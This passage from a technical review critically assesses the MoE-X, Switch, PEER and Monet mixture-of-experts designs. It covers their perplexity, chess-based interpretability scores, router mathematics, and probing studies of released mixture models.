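| C | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2,585 | −0.68 | 0 |

Trained weights are not random draws, but only part of the estimate depends on that assumption. The mean m is exactly the average pre-activation of the expert's neurons, whatever the distribution of the weights. The formula for s is less secure, because it ignores any correlation between the weights on different inputs. The estimate still worked well when Yang and colleagues checked it on 5,000 sentences. The correlation between an expert's score and its actual number of active neurons was stronger than −0.95. (The formulas they give for implementing the router omit a square root and divide m by s² instead of s. This is probably a slip in notation, but in the code it would send some tokens to different experts.)

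Unlike a standard router, the MoE-X router has no weights of its own, so training can change where a token goes only by changing the experts or the token's representation. The router gives an expert a high score when the token points away from the average input vector of the expert's neurons. An expert with few active neurons is not necessarily useful for the token. If all its neurons were off, it would get the highest possible score but contribute nothing. Training for prediction discourages this, and an extra loss encourages the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts.

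The formula also limits how unequally the router can weight the experts. The score equals 1 − 2p, where p is the expected share of active neurons. If the two chosen experts have shares of 3% and 5%, their scores are 0.94 and 0.90, and softmax gives them weights of 0.51 and 0.49. Shares this low are realistic, since about 4% of the neurons in the selected experts were active in the chess version of MoE-X. A standard router can give nearly all the weight to the top-scoring expert, so this limit could plausibly make predictions worse.

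### Added computation

For N tokens, M experts, a model width of d and D hidden units per expert, a standard router needs about NMd multiplications. Computing every pre-activation in every expert would take NMDd. Yang and colleagues give their router's complexity as O((N + D)Md). It computes the means and variances of the weights once per batch, so each token then needs only short sums.

In the smaller language model, M is 8, D is 3,072 and d is 768, and a training batch contains 327,680 tokens. A standard router would use about 2 billion multiplications per layer on such a batch. The MoE-X router uses about 4 billion for its two sums and a few tens of millions for the statistics, while computing all the pre-activations would take 6.2 trillion. Per token, the MoE-X router uses roughly 12,000 multiplications and the two active experts use 9.4 million. The weights are fixed after training,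 so the model could then store the statistics instead of recomputing them.

### Why the experts become sparser during training

The router's scores depend on the experts' input weights, and Yang and colleagues let the gradient pass through the scores into those weights. Suppose the model would predict a token better if expert 3 had more influence. Gradient descent then tries to raise the expert's score, which means lowering m/s. One way to do so is to lower m, the average pre-activation. The derivative of the score with respect to m is

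$$\frac{\partial\,\text{score}}{\partial m} = -\frac{2\,\varphi(m/s)}{s}$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The derivative is always negative, so the update shifts all the expert's neurons away from the token by the same small amount. If a neuron helps with the prediction, the gradient through the expert's output pushes it back up. The other neurons tend to fall below zero and switch off.

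This argument is incomplete because the routing weights add up to one. When one chosen expert gains weight, the other loses it, and the same gradient pushes the second expert's neurons to be more active. Whether the experts become sparser overall therefore has to be measured. In a model with ReLU experts, two of eight active, Yang and colleagues counted about 313 active neurons with a standard router and 166 with theirs. Some of this drop must come from picking the sparser experts, which would happen even if the router didn't affect the experts' weights. Training a version that blocks the gradient from the router to the experts would separate the two effects.

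### Perplexity against GPT-2 and a standard mixture

Yang and colleagues trained language models of two sizes on a 10-billion-token subset of FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Each model trained for 100,000 steps, with 320 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, for a total of 32.8 billion tokens, or about three passes over the subset. The dense baselines were GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, trained on the same text. The standard mixture was a version of the Switch Transformer, which Google researchers designed for efficiency. Like MoE-X, it had eight experts per layer and used two for each token.

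The table gives perplexity on four text datasets and the corresponding differences in loss. A negative difference means MoE-X had the lower loss.

| Test text | Size | GPT-2 | Switch | MoE-X | MoE-X loss against GPT-2 | MoE-X loss against Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Small | 22.83 | 18.36 | 19.42 | −0.162 | +0.056 |
| Lambada | Small | 32.71 | 27.63 | 28.11 | −0.152 | +0.017 |
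| WikiText-103 | Small | 49.89 | 45.22 | 43.80 | −0.130 | −0.032 |
| WikiText-2 | Small | 44.36 | 38.90 | 42.58 | −0.041 | +0.090 |
| OpenWebText | Medium | 17.19 | 15.43 | 14.78 | −0.151 | −0.043 |
| Lambada | Medium | 24.31 | 20.82 | 21.34 | −0.130 | +0.025 |
| WikiText-103 | Medium | 37.87 | 35.41 | 35.01 | −0.079 | −0.011 |
| WikiText-2 | Medium | 35.70 | 34.71 | 35.16 | −0.015 | +0.013 |

According to the abstract, MoE-X has a perplexity "better than GPT-2", and it beat the GPT-2 model with the same label in all eight comparisons. However, the models share little besides width, depth and training text. The totals below are calculated from the models' dimensions, and training compute is calculated as if every model started from scratch.

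| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training compute, GPT-2 of the same label = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 124M | 1 |
| MoE-X Small, Switch Small | 180M | about 520M | 1.45 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 354M | 354M | 1 |
| MoE-X Medium, Switch Medium | 555M | about 1.76B | 1.57 |

The two GPT-2 models allow a rough estimate for a dense model with 180 million parameters. On OpenWebText, the loss falls by 0.284 between 124 and 354 million parameters. If it falls linearly with the logarithm of size, a dense model with 180 million parameters would have a perplexity of about 20.6, and MoE-X Small's advantage in loss would shrink from 0.162 to 0.06. By the same method, the advantage would be about 0.05 on Lambada and 0.03 on WikiText-103, and MoE-X would be behind by 0.04 on WikiText-2. These estimates are probably still too favorable to MoE-X, because returns to size usually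 diminish, so a dense model of intermediate size would do better than a straight line predicts.

MoE-X does worse when memory is the limit. GPT-2 Medium stores about a third fewer parameters than MoE-X Small but had a lower loss on all four test sets, by 0.12 to 0.18, though it uses about twice as many parameters per token.

The comparison with Switch is much fairer, since the two models have the same number of active parameters, have almost the same total, and were trained on the same amount of text. The small MoE-X had a higher loss than Switch on three of the four test sets, and its average loss over all four was 0.033 higher. The medium MoE-X had a lower loss on two of the sets, and its average was 0.004 lower. Yang and colleagues reasonably describe Switch as slightly ahead but comparable.

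The results are inconsistent, which makes it hard to conclude more. On OpenWebText, MoE-X was clearly worse than Switch at the small size and clearly better at the medium size. Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of this is chance. Most of the gaps between MoE-X and Switch are larger than the differences between repeated runs of Ternovtsii and Bilak's small model, but that experiment used a different architecture and different data.

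The four test sets also provide fewer than four independent tests, because the two WikiText sets presumably contain the same articles. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) introduced both, and each has 60 articles and 245,569 tokens. They differ in vocabulary, with WikiText-2 replacing 2.6% of its tokens with a marker for unknown words and WikiText-103 replacing 0.4%. Yet the small MoE-X was ahead of Switch by 0.032 on one version and behind by 0.090 on the other. If this reversal comes from the treatment of rare words, at least one of the results is weak evidence of how well the models predict ordinary text.

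An experiment with a different design shows how misleading a dense baseline can be. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested a mixture in which every selected expert reads the whole input but writes to a single output coordinate of its own, so two experts can't add to the same coordinate in the same layer. They trained two runs of each architecture on 10 billion tokens, with nearly equal computation per token. The new design's average loss was 2.417, which was 0.035 better than the dense models' 2.452 but about 0.20 worse than the standard mixture's 2.22. The standard mixture had a third more total parameters and used 3% more computation, which accounts for some of the gap. Even allowing for that, MoE-X appears to have stayed much closer to the standard mixture it was compared with.

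### Whether the language models were upcycled

Upcycling means starting a mixture of experts from the weights of a trained dense model. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024) presents it as a way to add capacity without the compute needed to train from scratch. This saves compute for a developer who already has the dense model, but a comparison at equal training compute must also count the compute used to train that model.

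In their chess experiments, Yang and colleagues upcycled MoE-X, meaning they initialized it from a dense model. They reasoned that, with two of eight experts active, each expert trains on only a quarter of the tokens and so is undertrained compared with a dense layer. For the language models, they describe pretraining on FineWeb and list the settings, but do not mention a dense starting point. This suggests that they trained these models from scratch, though they do not say so explicitly in the preprint, which has only one version, from March 2025.

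If the small MoE-X was upcycled from a fully trained GPT-2 Small and then trained for all 100,000 steps, its total training compute would be about 2.45 times that of GPT-2, instead of 1.45, and it would have seen twice as much text. At the medium size, the compute ratio would be about 2.57. The comparison with Switch would still be fair if both mixtures started from dense weights. If only MoE-X did, its extra training could make the performance loss from its router and activation function look smaller than it is.

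No fixed correction can remove this uncertainty. In *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Liew et al. found that the benefit of upcycling depends on how much text the model saw before and after the conversion, and that upcycling becomes less efficient at large compute budgets. They conclude that it outperforms training from scratch only under certain conditions.

Upcycling can also leave this router with no basis for choosing between experts. If all eight experts start as exact copies of one dense layer, their weights have the same means and variances, so they receive the same score on every token. A standard router has its own random starting weights, so it can score identical experts differently. MoE-X would need small random changes to the copies or an arbitrary rule for breaking ties.

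### The detection test

To measure how well the neurons can be described in words, Yang and colleagues used a method from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). One language model, the explainer, reads pieces of text on which a neuron is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model, the scorer, uses the description to predict which new pieces of text activate the neuron. The score is the share of correct predictions.

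For MoE-X, both the explainer and the scorer were Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Yang and colleagues recorded activations on 10 million tokens of web text and gave the explainer 20 examples per neuron, each 32 tokens long. They tested 1,000 randomly chosen neurons or features per model, with 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples for each, so guessing would score 50%. The activating examples included ten from each tenth of the activation range. Covering the whole range matters because Paulo and colleagues found that a description based only on the strongest examples often fails to cover the weaker ones.

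They examined the eighth of 12 layers in the small models and the 16th of 24 in the medium ones, because they had found in chess that middle layers were the easiest to interpret. The main baseline was a sparse autoencoder trained on the output of GPT-2 Small's eighth layer. MoE-X Small roughly matched the autoencoder, and MoE-X Medium did better. The accuracies appear only in a chart, so the size of MoE-X Medium's lead is uncertain.

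The result for MoE-X Small is more informative than the one for MoE-X Medium, which has more than four times as many active parameters as the GPT-2 model behind the autoencoder, so its lead could come from size rather than design. The MoE-X Small result suggests that a model's own neurons can be about as easy to describe as the features of a separately trained autoencoder, without the rise in perplexity that comes from running GPT-2 through one. The test also compares different parts of a network. The autoencoder's features describe the running total of what the first eight layers have computed, while the MoE-X neurons belong to a single feedforward layer.

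A high detection score is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Paulo and colleagues call the test "forgiving" because the scorer only has to recognise the right kind of passage, not find the token that activates the neuron. A polysemantic neuron could also score highly if the explainer listed both of its meanings.

Sparsity probably raises the score in one way and lowers it in another. Random text seldom resembles what a rarely active neuron responds to, so the scorer can easily reject the non-activating examples. But a neuron in MoE-X also counts as inactive whenever the router sends the token to other experts, even if the text fits the neuron's description, which would make a good description look wrong.

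Scores from other papers give only a rough sense of scale. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a median detection accuracy of 0.75 for autoencoder features. But *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) argues that most of the variation in such scores comes from choices in the testing procedure. It also calculates detection as the area under a curve instead of the share of correct answers. Even Yang and colleagues, who followed the original method closely, gave the explainer half as many examples as Paulo and colleagues did.

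The example neurons they list have clear but mostly superficial meanings. One responds to abbreviations with dots, another to currency symbols before numbers, and others to hashtags, ellipses and the colon in a time such as 12:30. Of the 15 in the longest list, only the neuron for times of day, such as "evening" and "morning", clearly responds to meaning rather than punctuation, spelling or number format.

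Yang and colleagues discuss the detection result only in relation to the autoencoder, so they leave open how much of MoE-X's score comes from its router and ReLU neurons, and how much a standard mixture would have achieved anyway. Mankash and colleagues scored a standard mixture, but they tested the coordinates of each layer's output instead of its neurons. They also checked whether a description fitted its own coordinate better than descriptions borrowed from other coordinates did. Their design scored 0.523, a sparse autoencoder on the dense model 0.489, and the dense model itself 0.375. The standard mixture, which had the best predictions of the architectures in that experiment, had the least readable outputs, with a score of 0.268.

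## Five expert designs trained side by side on chess

Yang and colleagues also trained Switch, PEER, both versions of Monet, MoE-X and four dense models on the same chess games. They used the same tests to measure how well each model predicted moves and how interpretable its neurons were. Chess allows a more objective test of interpretability than written descriptions do, because a program can check which pieces were on the board when a neuron was active.

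The data are 16 million games from the website Lichess, written as strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Each character is a token, and a string can be up to 1,023 characters long. The models have eight layers and a width of 512, and receive only the moves, not the board. According to the main text, each model trained for 60,000 iterations on batches of 100 strings, which is about 6 billion characters. A table in the appendix lists 600,000 iterations instead.

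### Chess boards as ground truth

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) introduced both interpretability scores to evaluate sparse autoencoders. The paper's chess model predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time, so it must have kept track of the position. Its features might therefore represent facts such as "there is a white knight on f3". There are 768 such facts, called board-state properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. Replaying the moves shows which are true at any point in a game, so nobody has to judge what a neuron means.

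Both scores treat each neuron as a detector. A neuron counts as active when its value exceeds some fraction of its maximum, and the researchers try ten fractions between 0 and 0.9. Precision is the share of the neuron's active positions in which a property is true. Recall is the share of the positions with that property in which the neuron is active. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{positions where the neuron is active and the property is true}}{\text{positions where the neuron is active} + \text{positions where the property is true}}$$

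Coverage is the best F1 score that any neuron achieves for each property, averaged over all the properties. It equals 1 only if every property has a neuron that detects it perfectly.

Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the whole board. A neuron counts as a detector of a property if it detects that property with a precision of at least 0.95 in a first set of 1,000 games. In another 1,000 games, any active detector counts as a prediction that its property is true. The score is again F1, comparing the predicted pieces with the real ones and averaged over positions.

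Suppose a white knight is on f3 in 40 of 100 positions. Neuron A is active in 30 positions, 27 of them with the knight there, so its precision is 0.9 and its F1 score is 54/70, or 0.77. Neuron B is active in only 10 positions, all with the knight there, so its precision is 1 but its F1 score is 20/50, or 0.4. Of the two neurons, coverage uses only A and reconstruction uses only B. Four neurons like B, each active in a different quarter of the positions with the knight on f3, would together reconstruct this property perfectly, but its coverage would remain at 0.77.

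Reconstruction can be high even when no neuron represents a single property. For example, a neuron active only in one common opening position could precisely detect 30 pieces at once. Karvonen and colleagues therefore use coverage to measure monosemanticity, and reconstruction to measure how much of the model's information the features capture.

The best sparse autoencoders they trained on the chess model reached a coverage of 0.48 and a reconstruction of 0.85, compared with 0.11 and 0.01 for autoencoders trained on a model with random weights. Linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the correct answers, scored 0.98 on both, so nearly all of the board can be read from the model's activations. They warn that researchers chose the properties, so a neuron with a clear meaning outside the list adds nothing to either score.

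### The results

Yang and colleagues compared the models by scoring the feedforward neurons in the sixth layer. In the expert models, they multiplied each neuron's activation by the weight the router gave its expert. They report strictly matching active parameters, with 4,096 hidden neurons per layer in the dense models and two active experts of 2,048 neurons each in the expert models.

| Model | Reconstruction | Coverage | Validation loss |
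|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 0.840 | 0.428 | 0.211 |
| Switch | 0.734 | 0.424 | 0.212 |
| Dense, GELU (GPT-2) | 0.608 | 0.356 | 0.213 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.581 | 0.312 | 0.215 |
| Monet-HD | 0.528 | 0.312 | 0.210 |
| Monet-VD | 0.482 | 0.283 | 0.212 |
| PEER | 0.426 | 0.323 | 0.214 |
| Dense, GEGLU | 0.394 | 0.255 | 0.209 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.343 | 0.306 | 0.216 |

GEGLU multiplies two projections of the input together, and SoLU lets strongly active neurons suppress the others. Yang and colleagues included both because other researchers had proposed them as aids to interpretability, but both scored below the ordinary GELU model. GEGLU had the lowest loss of all and the lowest coverage. (It needs three matrices where the other dense layers need two. If it also had 4,096 neurons, it had half again as many feedforward weights, which may explain its low loss.)

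The losses range only from 0.209 to 0.216, and all five expert models are within 0.003 of the GELU model. The designs differ much more clearly in reconstruction, where MoE-X and Switch did better than the GELU model, while PEER and both versions of Monet did worse. Switch and MoE-X have nearly the same coverage.

The models' dimensions imply about 42 million total parameters for the GELU model and about 143 million each for Switch and MoE-X. Switch and MoE-X also have 16,384 neurons in the layer under test, compared with 4,096 in the GELU model. Coverage uses the best neuron for each property, so a larger pool gives more chances of a good match. Karvonen and colleagues found that larger autoencoders scored higher on both measures, even when the usual measures of autoencoder quality showed no difference.

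Some of the mixtures' advantage may therefore come from width alone. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues varied the width of dense models, and one with 8,192 neurons per layer reached a coverage of 0.53, compared with 0.428 for MoE-X. That dense model had about half as many total parameters as MoE-X but nearly twice as many active ones. Its coverage was also surprisingly far above the 0.356 of the dense model in the table, so the two experiments may have used different training settings.

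### ReLU, the router and upcycling

MoE-X differs from Switch in its ReLU experts and its router, and Yang and colleagues tested each change separately.

| Experts | Router | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | standard (Switch) | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| GELU | sparsity-aware | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| ReLU | standard | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| ReLU | sparsity-aware (MoE-X) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

ReLU alone raised reconstruction by 0.095, about 90% of MoE-X's lead over Switch. The router added another 0.011. Neither change alone improved coverage, and the two together raised it by only 0.004. ReLU probably produced more neurons like B in the example, which are precise but active in only some of the positions where a property is true. It also made the activations far sparser. With the sparsity-aware router, about 166 neurons per token were non-zero with ReLU and 4,091 with GELU. The GELU count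 overstates the difference, because many GELU values are slightly negative and both scores count those as inactive.

ReLU lowered both scores in the dense model, so it does not reliably improve interpretability by itself. Its benefit seems to depend on something else in the mixture, possibly the larger number of neurons.

How MoE-X was trained matters even more than ReLU. Interpretability kept rising with longer training even after the loss had levelled off, so Yang and colleagues upcycled MoE-X from a dense model to make up for its experts' shorter training. They also trained MoE-X from scratch and gave a dense model extra training for comparison.

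| Training | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, continued | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| MoE-X from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X upcycled | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Upcycling raised MoE-X's reconstruction score by 0.183, nearly twice as much as ReLU did. The comparison with the dense model still holds, because the dense model scored much lower than the upcycled MoE-X even with extra training. The comparison with Switch is less certain, because the paper doesn't specify whether Yang and colleagues upcycled Switch too. If they did, the ablation is sound. If they trained Switch from scratch, the fair comparison is with MoE-X trained from scratch, which Switch beat by 0.026 in coverage and 0.077 in reconstruction.

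Nothing in the paper suggests that Monet or PEER started from a trained model. When MoE-X is trained from scratch, its lead over Monet-HD in reconstruction shrinks from 0.312 to 0.129, though the ranking stays the same. Starting from a trained model also improved MoE-X's validation loss, and Yang and colleagues give no loss for the version trained from scratch. The table therefore doesn't show how well MoE-X predicts at equal training compute.

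### The product-key hypothesis

Yang and colleagues suggest that Monet and PEER scored poorly because product keys make the experts' scores depend on one another. They argue that experts must function independently to be interpretable.

The dependence is easy to state exactly. In PEER, the score of expert (i, j) is the sum of two half-scores, u_i + v_j, so for any two experts (1, 1) and (2, 2),

$$s_{11} + s_{22} = s_{12} + s_{21}$$

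Suppose expert (1, 1) detects a knight on f3, expert (2, 2) detects a bishop on c4, and both pieces are on the board. If the half-scores are 5 and 2 in the first list and 1 and 4 in the second, the two useful experts each score 6. Expert (1, 2) scores 9, whether or not it is relevant to the position. In general, at least one of the two other experts scores at least as high as the lower-scoring useful one. Ties aside, a search that retrieves both useful experts therefore also retrieves another that may be irrelevant. Monet multiplies the half-weights instead, and all four experts are always active together.

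This matters less because the router's scores are not all that determines a neuron's activity. PEER has several heads, so one can retrieve (1, 1) while another retrieves (2, 2). Each PEER expert also has its own input vector, so an irrelevant expert's neuron can stay near zero even when the layer retrieves it. The chess scores use the neuron's activation times its routing weight, so such a neuron would count as inactive.

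The results don't fit the hypothesis very well either. Monet's experts are more interdependent than PEER's because Monet never selects among the pairings, so PEER should have scored higher on both measures. Its coverage was slightly better than Monet's, but its reconstruction was clearly worse. GEGLU and SoLU had the two lowest reconstruction scores, and neither uses product keys, so other design features can lower reconstruction scores at least as much. Monet also differs from Switch in that its experts share weights, which has nothing to do with routing scores. A neuron in one of Monet-HD's bottom halves belongs to every expert built from that half, so it can hardly have a meaning specific to one of them.

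Yang and colleagues did not test product keys on their own. One could do so by training the same layer of 4,096 small experts twice, once with an ordinary router and once with two lists of 64 half-keys. At a width of 512, the ordinary router would have about 2.1 million weights per layer, which is practical in a model this small. A lower score for the product-key version would directly support the hypothesis.

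### Whether the test was fair to Monet and PEER

The chess models are very small for these designs. The dense baseline has 42 million parameters, while Park and colleagues trained Monet at 850 million and above. The paper also leaves out the settings that define Monet and PEER: the number of experts, heads and neurons per expert in each, and whether PEER replaced every feedforward layer or only one, as in He's experiments.

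Without these settings, it is hard to interpret the claim that active parameters were matched. Matching 4,096 active neurons would take 4,096 active PEER experts, or somewhat fewer if the count includes the query networks. PEER's designer used 128 and never tried more than 512. The comparison therefore either used more active PEER experts than he had tested or gave PEER far fewer active parameters than the other models. Monet's active parameter count depends on whether one includes the expert halves whose results the router cancels.

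Too little training per expert probably hurt PEER too. An expert in MoE-X trains on a quarter of the tokens, while a PEER expert with He's settings would train on one in 8,192 on average, or about 750,000 characters in 60,000 iterations. Rarely active experts can also distort reconstruction, because Karvonen and colleagues' scoring rule sets no minimum number of activations. An expert that was active three times in the first 1,000 games could qualify as a precise detector by chance and then make false predictions in the remaining games.

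Monet faces a different problem. Park and colleagues claim that its experts, which they identify by routing score, are meaningful, but they don't claim this of the neurons inside them. A neuron score could miss an expert that is reliably chosen when there is a knight on f3. The natural test would apply coverage and reconstruction to the 262,144 routing scores. This objection doesn't apply to PEER, because each of its experts is a single neuron.

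Yang and colleagues also chose the sixth layer because reconstruction peaked there in an eight-layer GPT-style model, but other designs may represent the board best at a different depth. They built one of the competing designs and ran all the baselines themselves, which is normal in this field, but researchers usually tune their own design more carefully than the alternatives. They report one number per model, with no repeated runs or error bars, so the differences of 0.001 or 0.002 in loss could easily be noise, though the gaps of 0.1 or more in reconstruction are probably too large to be.

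Based on these results, Yang and colleagues call for "a thorough re-evaluation of this field". The call is reasonable for claims about neurons, since the neurons in Monet and PEER were no easier to interpret than those in a plain GPT-2 model in the one test that scored all of these designs together. But the test is too small and too poorly documented to refute Park and colleagues' claims about Monet's experts at full size.

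### What similar losses imply for language

The small spread in loss shows that none of the designs prevents a model from learning to predict a structured sequence. PEER, the worst of the five, had a loss only 0.001 higher than the GELU model's.

The losses and the gaps between them look small because the models predict single characters, many of which are nearly certain, such as spaces, full stops and move numbers. A loss of 0.213 is a perplexity of 1.24. The string "2.Nf3 Nc6" and the space after it take ten characters for two moves. At five characters per move, the full spread of 0.007 is 3% of the loss, or about 0.035 per move. That is about as large as the average difference between the small versions of MoE-X and Switch on English text, although a chess move and a word token are only loosely comparable.

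The differences in capacity that separate these designs on language also matter little on chess. Switch stores four times as many feedforward weights as the dense chess model, but its loss was only 0.001 lower. On OpenWebText, the small Switch model's loss was 0.22 lower than GPT-2's, though it had more active parameters as well as more total parameters. To predict chess moves, a model mostly needs the current position and some sense of how people play, whereas a language model also needs a vast number of rarely used facts. If extra parameters make so little difference to the loss on chess, a design that uses its parameters poorly will score almost as well as one that uses them efficiently.

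Chess losses predict little about language performance, as Monet's results show. On chess, Monet-HD had a slightly lower loss than Monet-VD, and both did at least as well as the dense model. But in Park and colleagues' language benchmarks, Monet-HD averaged lower than Monet-VD at every size, and both scored below the dense model.

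## How interpretable standard mixture-of-experts models are without a special design

A design such as Monet or MoE-X is worth a loss in capability only if it makes a model easier to interpret than a standard mixture of experts already is. The chess experiments gave some reason to doubt that it does, because Switch, a standard mixture, came within 0.004 of MoE-X in coverage. Three studies examine standard mixtures more directly. One studies a toy model, one the neurons and experts of released language models, and one the sequences of experts that tokens pass through. The last two seem to contradict each other about whether experts are monosemantic, but much of the conflict arises because they measured different things.

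### Superposition in toy mixtures

In the toy experiment by Chaudhari and colleagues, mixture-of-experts models packed fewer features into each dimension than a dense model with the same total parameters, but reconstructed their input less accurately. The mixtures had four experts of five dimensions each with one active, ten experts of two dimensions with two active, or twenty experts of one dimension with five active. They therefore used only four or five dimensions on each input, while the dense model used all 20, which probably explains some of the difference in reconstruction.

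Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the drop in superposition to network sparsity, meaning a low ratio of active to total experts. But this ratio stayed between 20% and 25% in all three mixtures, so the trend from four experts to twenty must come from something else, such as the number of experts or their small size.

The trend also depends on how one reads their formula for features per dimension:

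$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e} p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m}$$

Here W^e is the weight matrix of expert e, m is the expert's number of dimensions and k is the number of active experts. Each fully represented feature adds about 1 to the squared norm, so the squared norm roughly counts features. An expert that stores three features in two dimensions has 1.5 features per dimension. Chaudhari and colleagues describe p_e both as the probability that expert e is active and as its average routing weight. Dividing by k gives a proper average if p_e is the probability, because the probabilities add up to k. Routing weights already add up to one, so dividing them by k would make the score k times too small and cut the twenty-expert mixture's score to a fifth. The four-expert mixture has k = 1, so the choice between the two descriptions doesn't affect the finding that it has less superposition than the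 dense model.

Smaller experiments kept active parameters equal and used two or three features and one active expert. In these experiments, adding experts reduced both superposition and the average reconstruction error.

Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 mixture-of-experts models, each with ten experts, on 100 features. Superposition fell in these models but did not disappear. With ordinary random initialization, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly and 387 represented just one.

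### Probing single neurons

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee compared six released mixtures with six dense language models. They used k-sparse probing, which measures how many neurons a simple classifier needs to detect a concept. Suppose the concept is "this token is part of a superscript" in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of them with the concept.
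2. For each neuron, find the gap between its average activation on tokens with the concept and on tokens without it.
3. Keep the k neurons with the largest gaps, and train a logistic regression (a simple yes-or-no classifier) on their activations, using three-quarters of the tokens.
4. Calculate the classifier's F1 score on the remaining quarter.

They repeated this for values of k from 1 to 64. If a layer spreads the concept over many neurons, the score should be low at k = 1 and rise with k. If one neuron does as well as 64, the layer has a neuron that detects the concept by itself.

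They tested 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX features, 20 code features, and 10 simple text properties, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept and each k, they searched every layer of a dense model and every expert of a mixture-of-experts model, and kept the best result.

The main comparisons pair models with roughly the same number of active parameters: OLMoE with OLMo-1B, Qwen3-30B-A3B with Qwen3-4B, GLM-4.7-Flash with Llama-3.2-3B, and Mixtral 8x7B with Pythia-12B. In each of the last two pairs, the models come from different developers, so they also differ in training text and training compute.

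The mixtures scored higher in all four pairs, and the gap was widest at k = 1, where Herbst and colleagues describe the mixtures' scores as often near-perfect. They plot the averages but don't give the numbers. The plots' scales run from about 0.8 to 1, so the average gap cannot be much more than 0.2.

The mixtures' extra total parameters could explain their advantage. Herbst and colleagues checked this with the OLMo family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The last two columns below are calculated from the models' dimensions.

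| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Feedforward neurons | Layers or experts searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | about 1B | about 7B | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
| OLMo-1B | about 1B | about 1B | 131,072 | 16 |
| OLMo-7B | about 7B | about 7B | 352,256 | 32 |

OLMoE scored higher than both dense models. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing reduces polysemanticity more than total capacity does. This comparison is better evidence than the first alone, but OLMoE still has three times as many neurons as OLMo-7B, which gives it an advantage in a search for the best neuron.

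If the interpretability advantage is real, a developer gets it without losing capability at equal active parameters, since OLMoE also beat a dense model of similar active size in Monet's benchmark table.

Herbst and colleagues also found higher scores in mixtures with sparser routing. Mixtral, which uses 25% of its experts on each token, scored lowest, and models that use about 6%, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored highest. But Mixtral is the only model at 25%, and it was also the only one they loaded at reduced 8-bit precision. Its experts have 14,336 neurons each, compared with 768 in Qwen3, so these results can't separate the effect of sparse routing from that of small experts.

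### Why the probes may flatter mixtures

A high score at k = 1 means that some neuron detects the concept, but that neuron may also respond to other things. Suppose a neuron is active on every superscript and on all Korean text. On test tokens from physics papers, which contain almost no Korean, it would score close to 1 for superscripts despite being polysemantic. The same weakness affects dense models, but it matters more for a mixture because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens the router had sent to it. They did this to study each expert within its own domain, and they acknowledge that the router had already coarsely filtered the tokens.

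The filter can also raise the F1 score directly. In a balanced sample, a classifier that labels every example positive has an F1 of 0.67. If the router sends an expert so many superscripts that they make up 90% of its sample, the same classifier scores 0.95. The published description of the method does not mention rebalancing the sample after filtering, so a high score could be partly due to the router rather than the neuron.

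Small test samples could also produce part of the apparent benefit of sparse routing. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B receives about 312 of the 5,000 tokens on average, which leaves 78 for testing, and the model has 6,144 experts to search. If each expert's probe were truly 90% accurate, one or two would get all 78 tokens right by luck. Picking the best expert by test score would then turn up a neuron that looks perfect. Mixtral has only 256 experts, with about 312 test tokens each, so luck would raise its best score less.

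*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) reports a similar advantage for mixtures at k = 1, on features related to a user's preferred style. It used about 50,000 tokens per class, so its result is less likely to be due to luck. But it kept both the filter and the choice of the best expert.

A fairer test would run each probe on all the tokens and set a neuron's activation to zero whenever its expert is inactive. The chess scores were calculated this way, and Switch still beat the dense GELU model on both measures, though it had four times as many neurons. The probing method therefore probably doesn't explain all of the mixture models' advantage, but the size of that advantage in language models is uncertain.

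### From neurons to whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then treated the whole expert as the unit to interpret. They first had to decide when an expert counts as active, because an expert can receive a token and contribute almost nothing. They used the size of its contribution to the layer's output, the routing weight times the length of the expert's output vector:

$$g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert_2$$

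For each expert in 14 layers of three mixture-of-experts models, researchers collected the 40 text sequences where the expert's contribution was largest. A language model generated a one-sentence label for the expert from 20 of these sequences and the words that the expert's output made more likely. A scorer then used the label to distinguish ten of the remaining sequences from ten that activated other experts. Most labels reached an F1 above 0.8.

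Many labels described narrow operations instead of broad subjects. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, another continues chemical and biological suffixes, and a Qwen3 expert completes the names of Iranian provinces and districts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are fine-grained task specialists. An expert that closes brackets would be useful in both physics and economics, so this conclusion would fit the Monet experiments, where no OLMoE expert met the rule for a specialist in a school subject.

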